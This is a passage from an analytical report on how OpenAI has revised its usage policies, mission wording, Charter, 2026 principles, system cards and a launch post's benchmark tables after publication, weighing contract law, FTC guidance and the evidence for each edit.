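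"Clarified" is the wrong word for the change to the rules on high-stakes uses. A program that fills in and submits people's applications for housing benefit doesn't decide who gets the benefit, so its developer could reasonably have thought that the old rule on automated decisions didn't apply. Under the new rule, a submission that materially affects someone's access to an essential service needs human review, so the developer would have to add a step that the old wording didn't clearly require.

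The changelog's two omissions also matter. OpenAI can make exceptions for reasons other than national security, which it gives only as an example. The change to professional advice loosens the rule that had caused alarm a year earlier. Under the 2025 wording, a tenant who asked ChatGPT whether a landlord could keep the deposit might have wondered whether the question broke the rules. The new wording applies to people who build or offer tools for others, so the tenant's question is clearly allowed. OpenAI had a good reason to announce this change, because it removed much of the confusion, but didn't mention it in the log or on the help page.

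Customers had the help page, the link to the previous version and the sign-up form for notices, but much of this was already in place in October 2025. The main improvements are in the changelog, where OpenAI now names the subjects affected and gives the effective date separately from the entry date.

OpenAI reworded the help page after the policy took effect, but the page is a weak record of its own edits because it shows only how long ago the latest one was made. On 18 November it read "Updated: 23 days ago," which points to about 26 October, five days after OpenAI published the policy. On 5 December it read "Updated: 22 hours ago," which points to about 4 December. These dates can be worked out only because someone recorded when each copy of the page was saved.

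The new practice addresses much of the criticism that followed the January 2024 rewrite. Customers now have a month to read the new rules and can compare them with the old ones without going to an archive. If OpenAI had done the same then, anyone comparing the two versions could have noticed that the military ban was missing before the change took effect. But customers still can't rely on OpenAI's summary to include everything that matters, and OpenAI still uses the word "clarified" for changes that create new duties.

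### What contract law requires

The leading US case on changing a contract by editing a web page is *Douglas v US District Court* (2007), often called *Douglas v. Talk America*. It was decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Joe Douglas bought long-distance telephone service from AOL, and Talk America later took over the service. Talk America added extra charges, an arbitration clause, a ban on class actions and a clause choosing New York law. It posted the new contract on its website but, according to Douglas, never told him. He paid automatically by credit card and used the service for four more years without knowing about the new terms.

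The Ninth Circuit held that Douglas wasn't bound by terms he had not been told about. A revised contract is only an offer, and people can't accept an offer they don't know exists. Customers also have no duty to check a website for changes. In a footnote, the court pointed out that Douglas would have had to look every day and "compare every word" with his existing contract, work that trackers now do automatically.

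Internet Cases' *New provisions in online terms of service of no effect without notice* observed that the *Douglas* court did not define proper notice, and that it was unclear whether the original contract had treated continued use as acceptance of posted changes. OpenAI's terms of use have roughly such a clause, which requires users who disagree with a posted change to stop using the services. *Douglas* suggests that such a clause is weak where a user had no other notice, but doesn't settle the matter.

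More recent decisions suggest that an email can be enough notice of new terms. In *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile* (2026), Tile, which makes tracking devices, had emailed users a link to its new terms and told them that continued use would mean agreement. One plaintiff later found the email in a spam folder, and the other said she had never seen it. The Ninth Circuit held both to the new arbitration clause because they had kept using the app. It found that the email did not have to discuss every revision, though Tile could have done more, such as showing a pop-up in the app.

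In *Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email*, the law professor Eric Goldman called the court's method "novel (and dubious)" and criticised it for ignoring what Tile's old terms said about amendments. The court said that a mass email would not be enough in every case. In August 2026 another panel refused to enforce an arbitration agreement that an employer had emailed to its staff. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Thermo Fisher may have hit "send"*, the panel found that unopened emails and an expired deadline for opting out did not amount to agreement. Neither decision is binding precedent, and the second concerned an employee rather than a customer.

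These cases are relevant to OpenAI because California law governs its terms of use for most users outside Europe, although the terms send most disputes to arbitration. They suggest that OpenAI should do more than post a new rule before enforcing it against an existing user. A sign-up form reaches only people who already want updates. But the list of changes on the help page is more than the court required in *Tile*, at least for users who see it.

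In March 2023 OpenAI counted the usage policies as part of its terms of use. The current terms treat them as separate rules, so OpenAI's promise of thirty days' notice for harmful changes to "these Terms" may not cover them. A user could argue that it does, since people who break the policies can lose their account, but that argument would have been stronger under the 2023 arrangement.

Contract law is least useful against the kind of edit that has drawn the most criticism. It protects customers from new duties they didn't agree to, but OpenAI's removal of its military ban took a duty away, so customers had little to sue over. Most of the people who objected had no contract that the change could have broken.

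### The Federal Trade Commission's warning

Consumer protection law can apply even where a contract permits a change. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a US law against unfair or deceptive business practices. FTC staff addressed silent edits in *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), warning in the post's full title against "quietly changing your terms of service." Crowell & Moring's *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024) dates the post to 13 February, about a month after OpenAI's rewrite, but the post doesn't mention OpenAI.

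The warning, which is narrower than its title, concerns companies that collect people's data under one set of promises and then give themselves more freedom to use it, for instance to train AI. The FTC wrote that this may be unfair or deceptive if the company tells consumers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy. It cited its case against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products and had changed its privacy policy to allow sharing of customers' data without telling them or getting their consent. A more recent case involved a genetic testing company.

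Data gets special treatment because consumers can't take back what they have already handed over. A change to the usage policies normally affects only future conduct, so the warning wouldn't apply to most of the edits in OpenAI's changelog. It would be far more relevant if OpenAI quietly gave itself new rights over old conversations.

The warning was still on the FTC's website on 30 May 2026, though the agency had removed other posts about AI from the same period. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* reported that at least three were gone, including one on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* said the agency had not explained the removals. Khan chaired the FTC when it published the warning. The new leadership may have kept it because they agree with it, or may just not have got round to deleting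 it.

The FTC's more recent statements are better evidence of its position. In January 2026 Chris Mufarrige, the head of its consumer protection bureau, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among its planned rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026). But the FTC doesn't need a new rule to bring a deception case. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026), the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called the existing law a workhorse for deception and data security cases, but poorly suited to the modern data economy.

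In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological purposes. Holland & Knight (2026) linked the agency's approach to a federal plan to limit enforcement that could slow AI innovation while still acting against deception. The proposal rests on the same idea as the 2024 warning, that a company can break the law by concealing something that matters to its customers, though it doesn't address edited terms. The legal basis for the warning therefore still stands, even if the agency has lately shown more interest in what AI systems tell people than in how companies rewrite their terms.

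## The wording of the mission, the Charter and the 2026 principles

In February 2026 several outlets reported that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. OpenAI had removed it from the mission line in its nonprofit's tax return. That line is easy to confuse with two other texts that set out OpenAI's aims: the mission sentence in the 2018 Charter and the principles that Sam Altman published on 26 April 2026. OpenAI has changed the tax-return line five times but has apparently never changed the Charter sentence. The principles are a new document.

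### The mission line in the tax forms

Most US nonprofits have to file a return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) each year and briefly describe their mission in it. The returns are public, and ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page lists OpenAI's from 2016 to 2024. Willison points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026) that the IRS can use the mission description to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption.

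| Tax year | Main aim | Wording on safety | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | "Advance digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" | "Help the world build safe AI technology" | None (first version) |
| 2018–2019 | Same | Same | Sentence about community and openness removed |
| 2020 | "As a whole" removed | Same | "We think" becomes "OpenAI believes" |
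| 2021 | "Build general-purpose artificial intelligence" that "benefits humanity" | "Develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | "Goal" becomes "mission" |
| 2022–2023 | Build AI that "safely benefits humanity" | "Safely" added; the rest is the same | Minor |
| 2024 | "Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | None | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" removed |

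The table uses Willison's transcription, which matches OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020, 2023 and 2024.

The first deletion got little attention. OpenAI's 2018 tax return dropped an earlier statement that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way." This fits the Charter of the same year, in which OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published.

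The wording on safety became stronger before it disappeared. At first OpenAI wanted to help others build safe AI, then in 2021 it made this its own job, and in 2022 it added "safely" to the main aim. That word was only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, although all the returns before 2024 mentioned "safe AI technology." The Fortune article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) wrongly states that "safely" was in every filing before the word was dropped. The mission had six wordings, so it changed five times, not six as in the headline. The headline also calls "safely" a "core value," but OpenAI's core values were a separate list on its careers page.

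### When the line changed

OpenAI files a new tax return each year, so it didn't overwrite anything, and the old wording is still public. The change can be dated like an edit to a web page, from the versions before and after it. Altman signed the return for 2023 on 13 November 2024 and the return for 2024 on 17 November 2025, 369 days later. The later return uses the name "OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc," which the nonprofit took in the restructuring of October 2025, so someone was still working on the document after that, though the mission line could have been drafted earlier.

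These returns are better evidence than a snapshot in that they show who took responsibility for the wording, though not who wrote it. Altman declared under penalty of perjury that each was correct to the best of his knowledge.

Some coverage misdated the removal. *OpenAI's Strategic Pivot* (2026), an article dated 23 February, described it as an update "observed early Monday morning," but Altman had signed the return three months earlier.

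Gioino also described the 2024 return as the last in which OpenAI claimed tax-exempt status, but the OpenAI Foundation is still a nonprofit and has since filed a return for 2025. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report of 1 December on that return. The quoted passages cover the Foundation's money but not the return's mission line, so they don't show whether OpenAI has kept the short wording.

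### How Willison and Ebrahim found it

Willison copied the mission statement from each return between 2016 and 2024 into git, a system that records successive versions of a file. Git normally dates each version by when it was saved, so Willison had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fake the dates to show a history going back to 2016. The result is on Gist, a site for sharing short files.

This makes nine long PDF files readable in a couple of minutes. But the dates are artificial and show only the order of the versions, so anyone who wants to know when OpenAI changed the wording has to check the signatures on the forms.

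Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, found the change by reading the 2024 return. In an essay for The Conversation, Ebrahim reported noticing that "safely" was gone, "among other changes." Tufts republished the essay as *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, and Claims Journal (2026), an insurance trade publication, reprinted it on 17 February.

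Gioino credited Ebrahim with noticing the change first, but others may have noticed it earlier. Willison published on 13 February, and Ebrahim wrote in the essay that "highly specialized outlets" had already covered the deletion. The change took about three months to become widely known. A tracker monitoring OpenAI's policy pages would not have caught it.

### OpenAI's explanation

According to Gioino, OpenAI said when it announced its restructuring that it had "rephrased" its mission and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity."

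The quotation is genuine, but it comes from a post in which OpenAI (2024) argued that its corporate structure had to change, and it isn't about the tax form. The company published the post on 27 December 2024, ten months before it completed the restructuring. It dated the rephrasing to 2019, which can't explain why the longer wording stayed in the tax returns up to 2023 and then disappeared. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly explained that change.

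The post does show that the short wording is old. OpenAI also used it in 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. So for several years the company had two mission statements, a short one on its website without the word "safely" and a longer one in its tax returns. It added "safely" to the longer one during this time.

The simplest explanation is that someone preparing the 2024 return replaced the old paragraph with the sentence OpenAI was already using everywhere else. The restructuring would have been a natural time to do this, because OpenAI's October 2025 announcement, *Built to benefit everyone*, gave the Foundation and the new for-profit company the same mission. This is an inference from the dates, and a draft or internal email could prove it wrong.

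OpenAI has also described the mission's history inconsistently. In the October 2025 announcement, it wrote that it had been founded as a nonprofit in 2015 and was still dedicated to "that same mission," meaning the short sentence. *Our structure* gives the same impression. The purpose may be the same in spirit, but in the December 2024 post OpenAI had quoted a different original goal, the one about digital intelligence, and explained that it had changed the words.

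### Whether OpenAI dropped safety from its mission

The claim is true of the tax form's mission line. OpenAI removed "safely" and "safe AI technology" and added nothing similar.

The claim is much weaker when applied to the company's stated aims in general. On the next page of the same return, OpenAI explained that it had formed its Safety and Security Committee because it recognised the importance of building AI "that safely benefits humanity," the phrase it had removed from the mission line. Someone trying to erase the commitment would probably have removed the phrase there too.

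The Charter's mission sentence does not include the word "safely" either, but in the next sentence OpenAI writes that it "will attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI." One of the Charter's four headings is "Long-term safety," and the words "safe" and "safety" appear eight times in the very short text.

Ebrahim thinks the changes to the mission line "explicitly signal" that OpenAI now puts profits above the safety of its products. This goes too far. If the company had been using the short mission for years, adopting it in one more document is weak evidence of its priorities in 2025. Ebrahim acknowledges that OpenAI still mentions safety when it discusses its mission, and quotes a line from its website as an example. But that line comes from the December 2024 post, so it predates the return and doesn't show what the company thought afterwards.

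Ebrahim's argument about accountability is better. Under the terms of the restructuring, the for-profit company's board must consider only the mission, not financial interests, when it deals with safety and security. The wording of the mission therefore matters to these decisions. A director could cite "benefits all of humanity" to support releasing a powerful model quickly as easily as to support delaying it. A mission that included "safely" would give a regulator something more definite to cite.

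But Ebrahim also lists safeguards that don't depend on the wording, including the safety committee, whose powers could include halting a release. These seem more useful than the word "safely" in the mission statement, provided the people who hold the powers are independent. Their independence is a fair concern, because when the restructuring took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

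*Our structure* explains that the Foundation appoints the company's whole board and can replace directors at any time. Ebrahim and Gioino both wrote that the Foundation had given up about three-quarters of its control, but they based this on its 26% stake, which is a share of ownership.

The deletion of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" may be more telling than the deletion of "safely," which headlines focused on, because it better matches the change OpenAI made. The phrase had been in every tax return since 2016, and neither the Charter nor the 2026 principles has anything as direct. OpenAI would have had trouble keeping it, because under the new structure the Foundation's wealth depends on shares in a company whose investors expect a profit.

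### Whether the Charter changed

There is no sign that the Charter's mission sentence ever included the word "safely", so it is a mistake to take the February reports to mean that OpenAI cut it from the Charter.

The evidence that the whole text has stayed the same since 2018 is good but incomplete. A copy of OpenAI's page stored in June 2026 matches, word for word, the plain-text version of the Charter in AGORA, a public collection of AI laws and policies. AGORA's copy has no capture date, so the match doesn't prove what the page looked like in 2018. The wording also suggests that nobody has updated it. OpenAI still describes a strategy refined over "the past two years," which made sense in 2018 for a company founded in late 2015, and says it publishes most of its AI research "today." Comparing the live page with a 2018 snapshot would settle the question.

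The mission's meaning can change even if its wording stays the same, because it depends on what counts as AGI. The Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at work, but in the 2023 post OpenAI described it as AI systems "generally smarter than humans." These definitions differ because a system could do most jobs profitably without being smarter than humans in every way that matters. By December 2024 the company had returned to the Charter's definition.

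### The Charter and the 2026 principles compared

Altman's principles repeat the familiar mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity, but the list of commitments around it is different. Reporters often mistook the principles for a new mission. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, called them a "new mission statement," and heise online made the same mistake in its headline, *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

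| Subject | Charter (2018) | Principles (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AGI | Systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | None |
| A safer project close to AGI | Stop competing with it and start assisting it | No such pledge |
| Duty | "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity"; minimise conflicts of interest | Not mentioned |
| Power | Avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power" | Resist concentration; AI labs shouldn't make the key decisions alone |
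| Publishing research | Less in general, but more on safety, policy and standards | Not mentioned |
| Freedom for users | Not mentioned | "Very broad latitude," within limits on harm |
| Prosperity and infrastructure | Broadly distributed benefits | Cheap computing power, many data centres, perhaps new economic models |

Business Insider counted 12 mentions of "AGI" in the Charter and two in the principles, as reported in Digital Today's *OpenAI revamps operating principles for first time in 6 years* (the gap was actually eight years). Both numbers are correct, and the drop is even larger relative to length because the new text is more than twice as long. But Altman also writes about "superintelligence" and "truly general AI," so the drop partly reflects a change of vocabulary.

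Counting "commit" and "committed" may be more informative. The words appear five times in the Charter, each time attached to something fairly specific, and once in the 2026 principles, where OpenAI commits to helping "make the future better than the past," a promise nobody could show it had broken.

The most important omission is the pledge to assist a safer rival. OpenAI made it out of concern that the late stages of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions, and suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years. The pledge had large gaps, since OpenAI would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and would work out the details case by case, but it did name a situation in which the company would stop competing.

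In the closest passage in the principles, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before it continues. This is broader in one way, because it doesn't depend on a rival being ahead. But it offers a competitor less, because Altman describes an expectation rather than a commitment, and OpenAI would continue its own work once it considered the problems solved.

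Safety is less prominent in the principles than in the Charter, but Altman still writes that OpenAI needs to "make safe systems" and continue its work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). The principles also favour caution under uncertainty, with constraints relaxed as evidence accumulates.

### Which text governs

Altman didn't mention the Charter, which stayed online. OpenAI gives both texts the same role. The Charter's subtitle describes it as the principles OpenAI uses "to execute on OpenAI's mission," and Altman introduces his list as "the principles that guide our work."

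At first there was some reason to doubt that the new text was company policy. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* compared it to a personal mission statement and noted that OpenAI had credited it to Altman by name. OpenAI largely removed that doubt on 3 June 2026, when it wrote as a company in its public policy agenda that "five core principles" guide its work, and linked to Altman's text (OpenAI, 2026).

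That is the best evidence that the principles are now the working document. It doesn't show that OpenAI has withdrawn the Charter, and the company does not appear to have said publicly since then whether the Charter still applies. OpenAI can follow both texts at once on most points in the table, so the Charter's status matters mainly for the pledge to assist a safer rival. If the Charter still applies, OpenAI could one day have to stop competing with another laboratory, but if the principles replaced it, the company dropped its most demanding promise without announcing it.

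### The promise to explain changes

Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's operating principles change. If the 2026 principles replaced the Charter, OpenAI kept only part of that promise. The post is dated, and Altman gives some reasons for a new approach, including that OpenAI is now a much larger force in the world and that its early worry about releasing GPT-2 was misplaced. But he doesn't list what changed or explain why the pledge to assist a rival is missing.

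OpenAI could reply that the Charter still stands, so no principle changed and there was nothing to explain. That would be a good answer, but it would mean the pledge is still in force. The company could clear this up with one sentence at the top of the Charter.

The promise also lacks the practical details that OpenAI now provides for its usage policies. Altman didn't mention a changelog, a notice period or a link to earlier versions, and didn't define "operating principles." On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out a "core belief" that AI should maximise human empowerment and leave people in control. Empowerment was already one of the five principles, but the same passage gives this belief as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and the April text contains no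 such limit. If a core belief counts as an operating principle, OpenAI has promised to explain this change.

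## Reports and launch posts altered after publication

OpenAI has edited some documents within hours or days of publishing them, while reporters were still writing about the first version. It did this to a policy paper in January 2025, a system card in February 2025, and the launch post for its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026.

New documents often contain mistakes, so an edit soon after publication is easier to excuse than a change to a rule that customers have followed for a year. But most coverage of a report or model appears around its release, and readers seldom go back to check whether the text has changed.

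### The economic blueprint

On 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump took office, OpenAI published an economic blueprint with proposals for US policy on AI. In the original draft, the company wrote that AI models "should aim to be politically unbiased by default." The next day, TechCrunch reported that a newer draft didn't include that line.

Xinhua's *OpenAI revises policy doc to remove reference to "politically unbiased" AI* (2025) relayed the report and OpenAI's reply. A spokesperson said the edit was part of an effort to "streamline" the document, and that other OpenAI documents "make the point on objectivity." The spokesperson cited the Model Spec, OpenAI's public guide to how its models should behave, as an example.

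Xinhua dated the newer draft to Monday 13 January, also the date on the blueprint's web page. OpenAI therefore either replaced the paper on the day it came out or made the first draft available before the official release.

A wish to "streamline" OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025) is a weak explanation for cutting one short line. The edited paper still includes the story of Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of every car with a flag. The explanation would be more convincing if OpenAI had cut other passages at the same time, but Xinhua mentions only this one.

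The rest of the reply is better supported. Four days after the blueprint came out, OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI* (2025) said that the Model Spec tells ChatGPT to take an objective point of view because the company wants its models to be "as politically unbiased as possible by default," which is almost the same wording as the deleted line. In October, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) opened by saying that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction." The January deletion did not mean that OpenAI had given up on neutrality.

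The deleted line, however, was about AI models in general and appeared in a paper for policymakers, while the later posts are about OpenAI's own products. So OpenAI kept neutrality as a goal for ChatGPT but no longer recommended it to the government as a standard for the industry. No public evidence shows that this was the purpose of the edit.

Xinhua also reported that allies of Trump, including Elon Musk and the incoming White House AI adviser David Sacks, had accused chatbots of censoring conservative views, and that Sacks had called ChatGPT "programmed to be woke." OpenAI may have wanted to keep a contentious subject out of the paper. The company is less likely to have been trying to please these critics, since they were complaining about bias and the line called for less of it.

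OpenAI described the blueprint as "a living document" that it would update. In a note dated 20 February on the paper's web page, OpenAI (2025) said it had added proposals on training workers. The page has no note about the January deletion.

### The GPT-4.5 system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. The first version of the system card (OpenAI, 2025) began its chapter on severe risks with the words "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model, but it is OpenAI's largest LLM." LLM stands for large language model, and "frontier" usually refers to the most advanced models available.

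The system card went public before the launch post and the live presentation, so people had already read that line when OpenAI replaced the file. The researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out in the *GPT-4.5* issue of Interconnects, an AI newsletter, that the updated card linked from the launch post no longer had the line. He included the original for reference.

The deleted words are only the first half of a sentence, and Lambert doesn't quote the new wording, so OpenAI may have kept the part about GPT-4.5 being its largest model. The company does not appear to have explained the edit publicly, and the web page introducing the card, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, doesn't mention a revision.

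The label could matter because companies and governments often write safety rules for "frontier models" only. A company that promises to run certain tests on its frontier models can argue that its other models don't need them. In its economic blueprint, published six weeks before GPT-4.5, OpenAI wrote that it used red teamers (experts who try to make a system misbehave) to test its frontier models for national security risks.

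Whether GPT-4.5 belonged in that group depends on the definition. The blueprint defined frontier models as those that "lead on capability benchmarks." By that definition, leaving GPT-4.5 out was defensible, because it did worse than three earlier OpenAI systems, o1, o3-mini and deep research, on most of the card's tests for severe risks. Lambert still called it a frontier model, mainly because it was the largest model yet available to the general public. By Lambert's rough estimate, training it took ten times as much computing power as training GPT-4. A rule based on benchmarks could therefore exempt a model that a rule based on computing power would cover.

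Despite the label, OpenAI ran the tests called for by its main safety process, the Preparedness Framework. Its Safety Advisory Group rated the model's overall risk as medium, the highest rating the company's rules then allowed for a release. Two outside groups, Apollo Research and METR, also tested the model. METR had seven days' access to an earlier version.

The red teaming of GPT-4.5 was lighter than it could have been, because OpenAI reused difficult prompts from the red teaming of recent models instead of having people attack GPT-4.5 directly. OpenAI explained that models still did badly enough on these prompts for the results to be informative. Perhaps it would have done more for a model it considered frontier, but the system card doesn't connect the lighter testing to the decision not to call GPT-4.5 a frontier model.

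The edit also counts against the idea that OpenAI wanted to avoid its safety obligations, because removing the label made it harder to argue that GPT-4.5 fell outside promises about frontier models.

Marketing is at least as plausible a reason. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens (pieces of text) for GPT-4.5, thirty times what GPT-4o cost at the time, and "not a frontier model" is an awkward description of such an expensive product. An editor may also have found the phrase confusing. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

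### The GPT-6 Astra launch post

OpenAI made many more edits to the Astra post, and these changed numbers. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) traced them through Internet Archive snapshots. All times in the table are US Eastern.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 September, shortly after 2 p.m. | OpenAI publishes the post and later withdraws it |
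| 2:23 p.m. | First snapshot; Astra's hallucination rate is 4.2% |
| 3:11 p.m. | Fifth snapshot; the rate is still 4.2% |
| 3:32 p.m. | OpenAI links to the post on X, but the link returns an error |
| 3:50 p.m. | Sam Altman posts the link and mentions "a little snag"; some readers still get the error |
| 5:17 p.m. | The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 is down to 78% |
| 5:20 p.m. | Sixth snapshot; Astra's hallucination rate is 2% |
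| 4 September, 8:12 p.m. | Fortune publishes its article; the rate is back at 4.2% |

OpenAI gave Fortune three explanations for the withdrawal. It first blamed a bug in its publishing system, then an internet outage, and finally said that it couldn't disclose the reason but that the benchmark scores had nothing to do with it. The changing explanations justify suspicion about the withdrawal, but they aren't evidence that anyone manipulated the scores.

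The next table shows how the main scores changed. GPT-5.6 Sol is the OpenAI model that Astra replaced, and Opus 5 is another Anthropic model. Higher scores are better, except for hallucination rate.

| Test | Model | First version | Changed to | Evening of 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
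| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | No change | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench, internal version | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |
| HealthBench Professional | Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | No further change reported |
| HealthBench Professional | Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | No further change reported |

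OpenAI lowered the published hallucination rate, which measures how often a model makes things up, between 3:11 and 5:20 p.m. on 3 September. It had restored the earlier figure by 8:12 p.m. the next day, so the lower one was online for at most about 29 hours. A hospital comparing models during that time would have seen an error rate less than half the final figure.

The edit also lowered the hallucination rate of Sol, the older model. Sol hallucinated about 2.9 times as often as Astra in the first version and about 4.7 times as often in the second, although the gap in percentage points narrowed slightly. Because both rates fell, OpenAI had probably changed something about the test, such as the questions or the grading, and not just picked a better run for Astra.

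FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. The scores in the table are all consistent with a test of 41 problems, of which Astra solved 40. If that was the test size, Fable 5.1 went from 36 correct answers to 32 and then to 34, and Sol's score changed by one problem. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 grew from about 10 percentage points to about 20, then fell to about 15, so OpenAI reversed only half of the increase.

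Astra was ahead in every version, and outside evidence supports the ranking. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra had set a record on the mathematics index of Epoch AI, a research group. Fable 5.1 still led Epoch's software engineering index.

Other edits made Astra look less impressive by comparison. OpenAI more than doubled the older model Sol's score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit security flaws. It also raised both Anthropic models' scores by between one and two points on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical use. But it raised Astra's own score on a coding test too, from 57.7% to 57.9%.

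### Noise, errors and selective re-running

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points" and that the company had "made fixes" so the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. Results vary with the exact model version, the run, and the tools around the model. OpenAI also said it always checks its scores before publication, so a draft and a final version will normally differ.

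Noise explains why two runs differ, but not why OpenAI replaced one result with another and then restored the first. At least one of those edits must have been a mistake or a change of mind about which test conditions to report. Fable 5.1's drop of almost 10 points is also more than "a few," and OpenAI may not have run that test. Forlini says scores for other companies' models usually come from published leaderboards.

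OpenAI gave a clearer explanation for the ExploitBench change, saying that Sol's 11.5% came from a reasoning level customers couldn't buy and that it was looking into restoring the 5.5%. According to a disclaimer on the post, scores are "the maximum at any effort," which may explain why the table included a result from an unavailable setting.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the edits. Chen told Fortune that the model version, settings, tools and grading are typically all still changing in the last days before a launch. Chen would still like companies that revise a score to report what changed about the test.

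Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious. Asked about "benchmaxxing," the practice of re-running tests under different conditions to get the highest score, they said that a company can do this very quickly and that it is "better for their marketing." They also complained that the system card gave almost no details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the chapter on hallucinations takes up about a page, which is consistent with their complaint.

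Re-running a test and reporting only the best score can mislead even if every run is done honestly. If a model's scores scatter around its true score with a standard deviation of 2 points, a single run will be right on average, but the best of five will be about 2.3 points too high on average. A company that reports its own model's best run and takes its rivals' scores from a leaderboard unfairly favors its own model.

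Selective re-running doesn't explain the edits to the Astra post very well. It should mostly help the company's own model, but several of the changes helped Anthropic's models or Sol, and OpenAI soon reversed the largest improvement for Astra. It looks more like several teams were still hurrying to correct the table. Forlini says different research teams at OpenAI calculate different scores and send them to a central team to publish. The small rise in the coding score could still have come from a re-run, as Forlini suggests.

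Test conditions can matter far more than any of these edits. In the draft that OpenAI gave reporters before the launch, Astra scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. A 3 September copy of OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9%, just over one point higher, though Forlini gives the published figure as 99.99%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, also found 99.9% when Astra had a particularly powerful harness (the set of tools a model can use), but only 63%, about 37 points lower, with the standard one.

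### Later corrections and old numbers

The scores in the post's introduction seem to have stayed the same. In a copy from 5 September, OpenAI still gave Astra 98% on FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. The Filipino translation has 99% for ARC-AGI-3, so comparisons are reliable only between copies in the same language. Fortune had not added a correction to its article by 4 November. No one appears to have reported publicly whether OpenAI restored Sol's 5.5%.

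Some of the replaced numbers still appear elsewhere. The software company Vellum credits OpenAI's announcement for Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score of 87.8%, the figure from the first version. Vellum also noticed that another site had 98.6% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, and guessed that the difference came from the harness. The 98.6% figure more likely came from the draft that reporters received. The Next Web (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%, the figures that OpenAI restored.

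### The labelled update to the GPT-5.5 system card

OpenAI had been more open about an earlier edit to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which it published on 23 April 2026 and changed a day later. In the introduction, OpenAI gives the date of the update and says it added information about safeguards for the API, the service developers use to build on its models. A developer who had read the card on the first day would know which subject to reread. But the note doesn't identify the new sentences, so finding them would still take a snapshot from 23 April.

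The card also explains why some scores differ from those in earlier documents, which is close to what Chen asked for. OpenAI says it now adjusts HealthBench scores for answer length, because long answers can earn points without being more useful. On the professional version of the test, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. It also recalculated older models' scores and warns that the new figures may not match previous cards.

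Even this card has a small mistake that OpenAI could reasonably correct. It gives the average length of GPT-5.5's answers on that test as 3,818 characters in a table but 3,893 in the text below.

More recently, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, included a section for recording edits. This "Change log" is the first item in the card's contents, whereas the Astra card's contents began with a safety overview.

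## Changes to safety commitments and the duty to publish them

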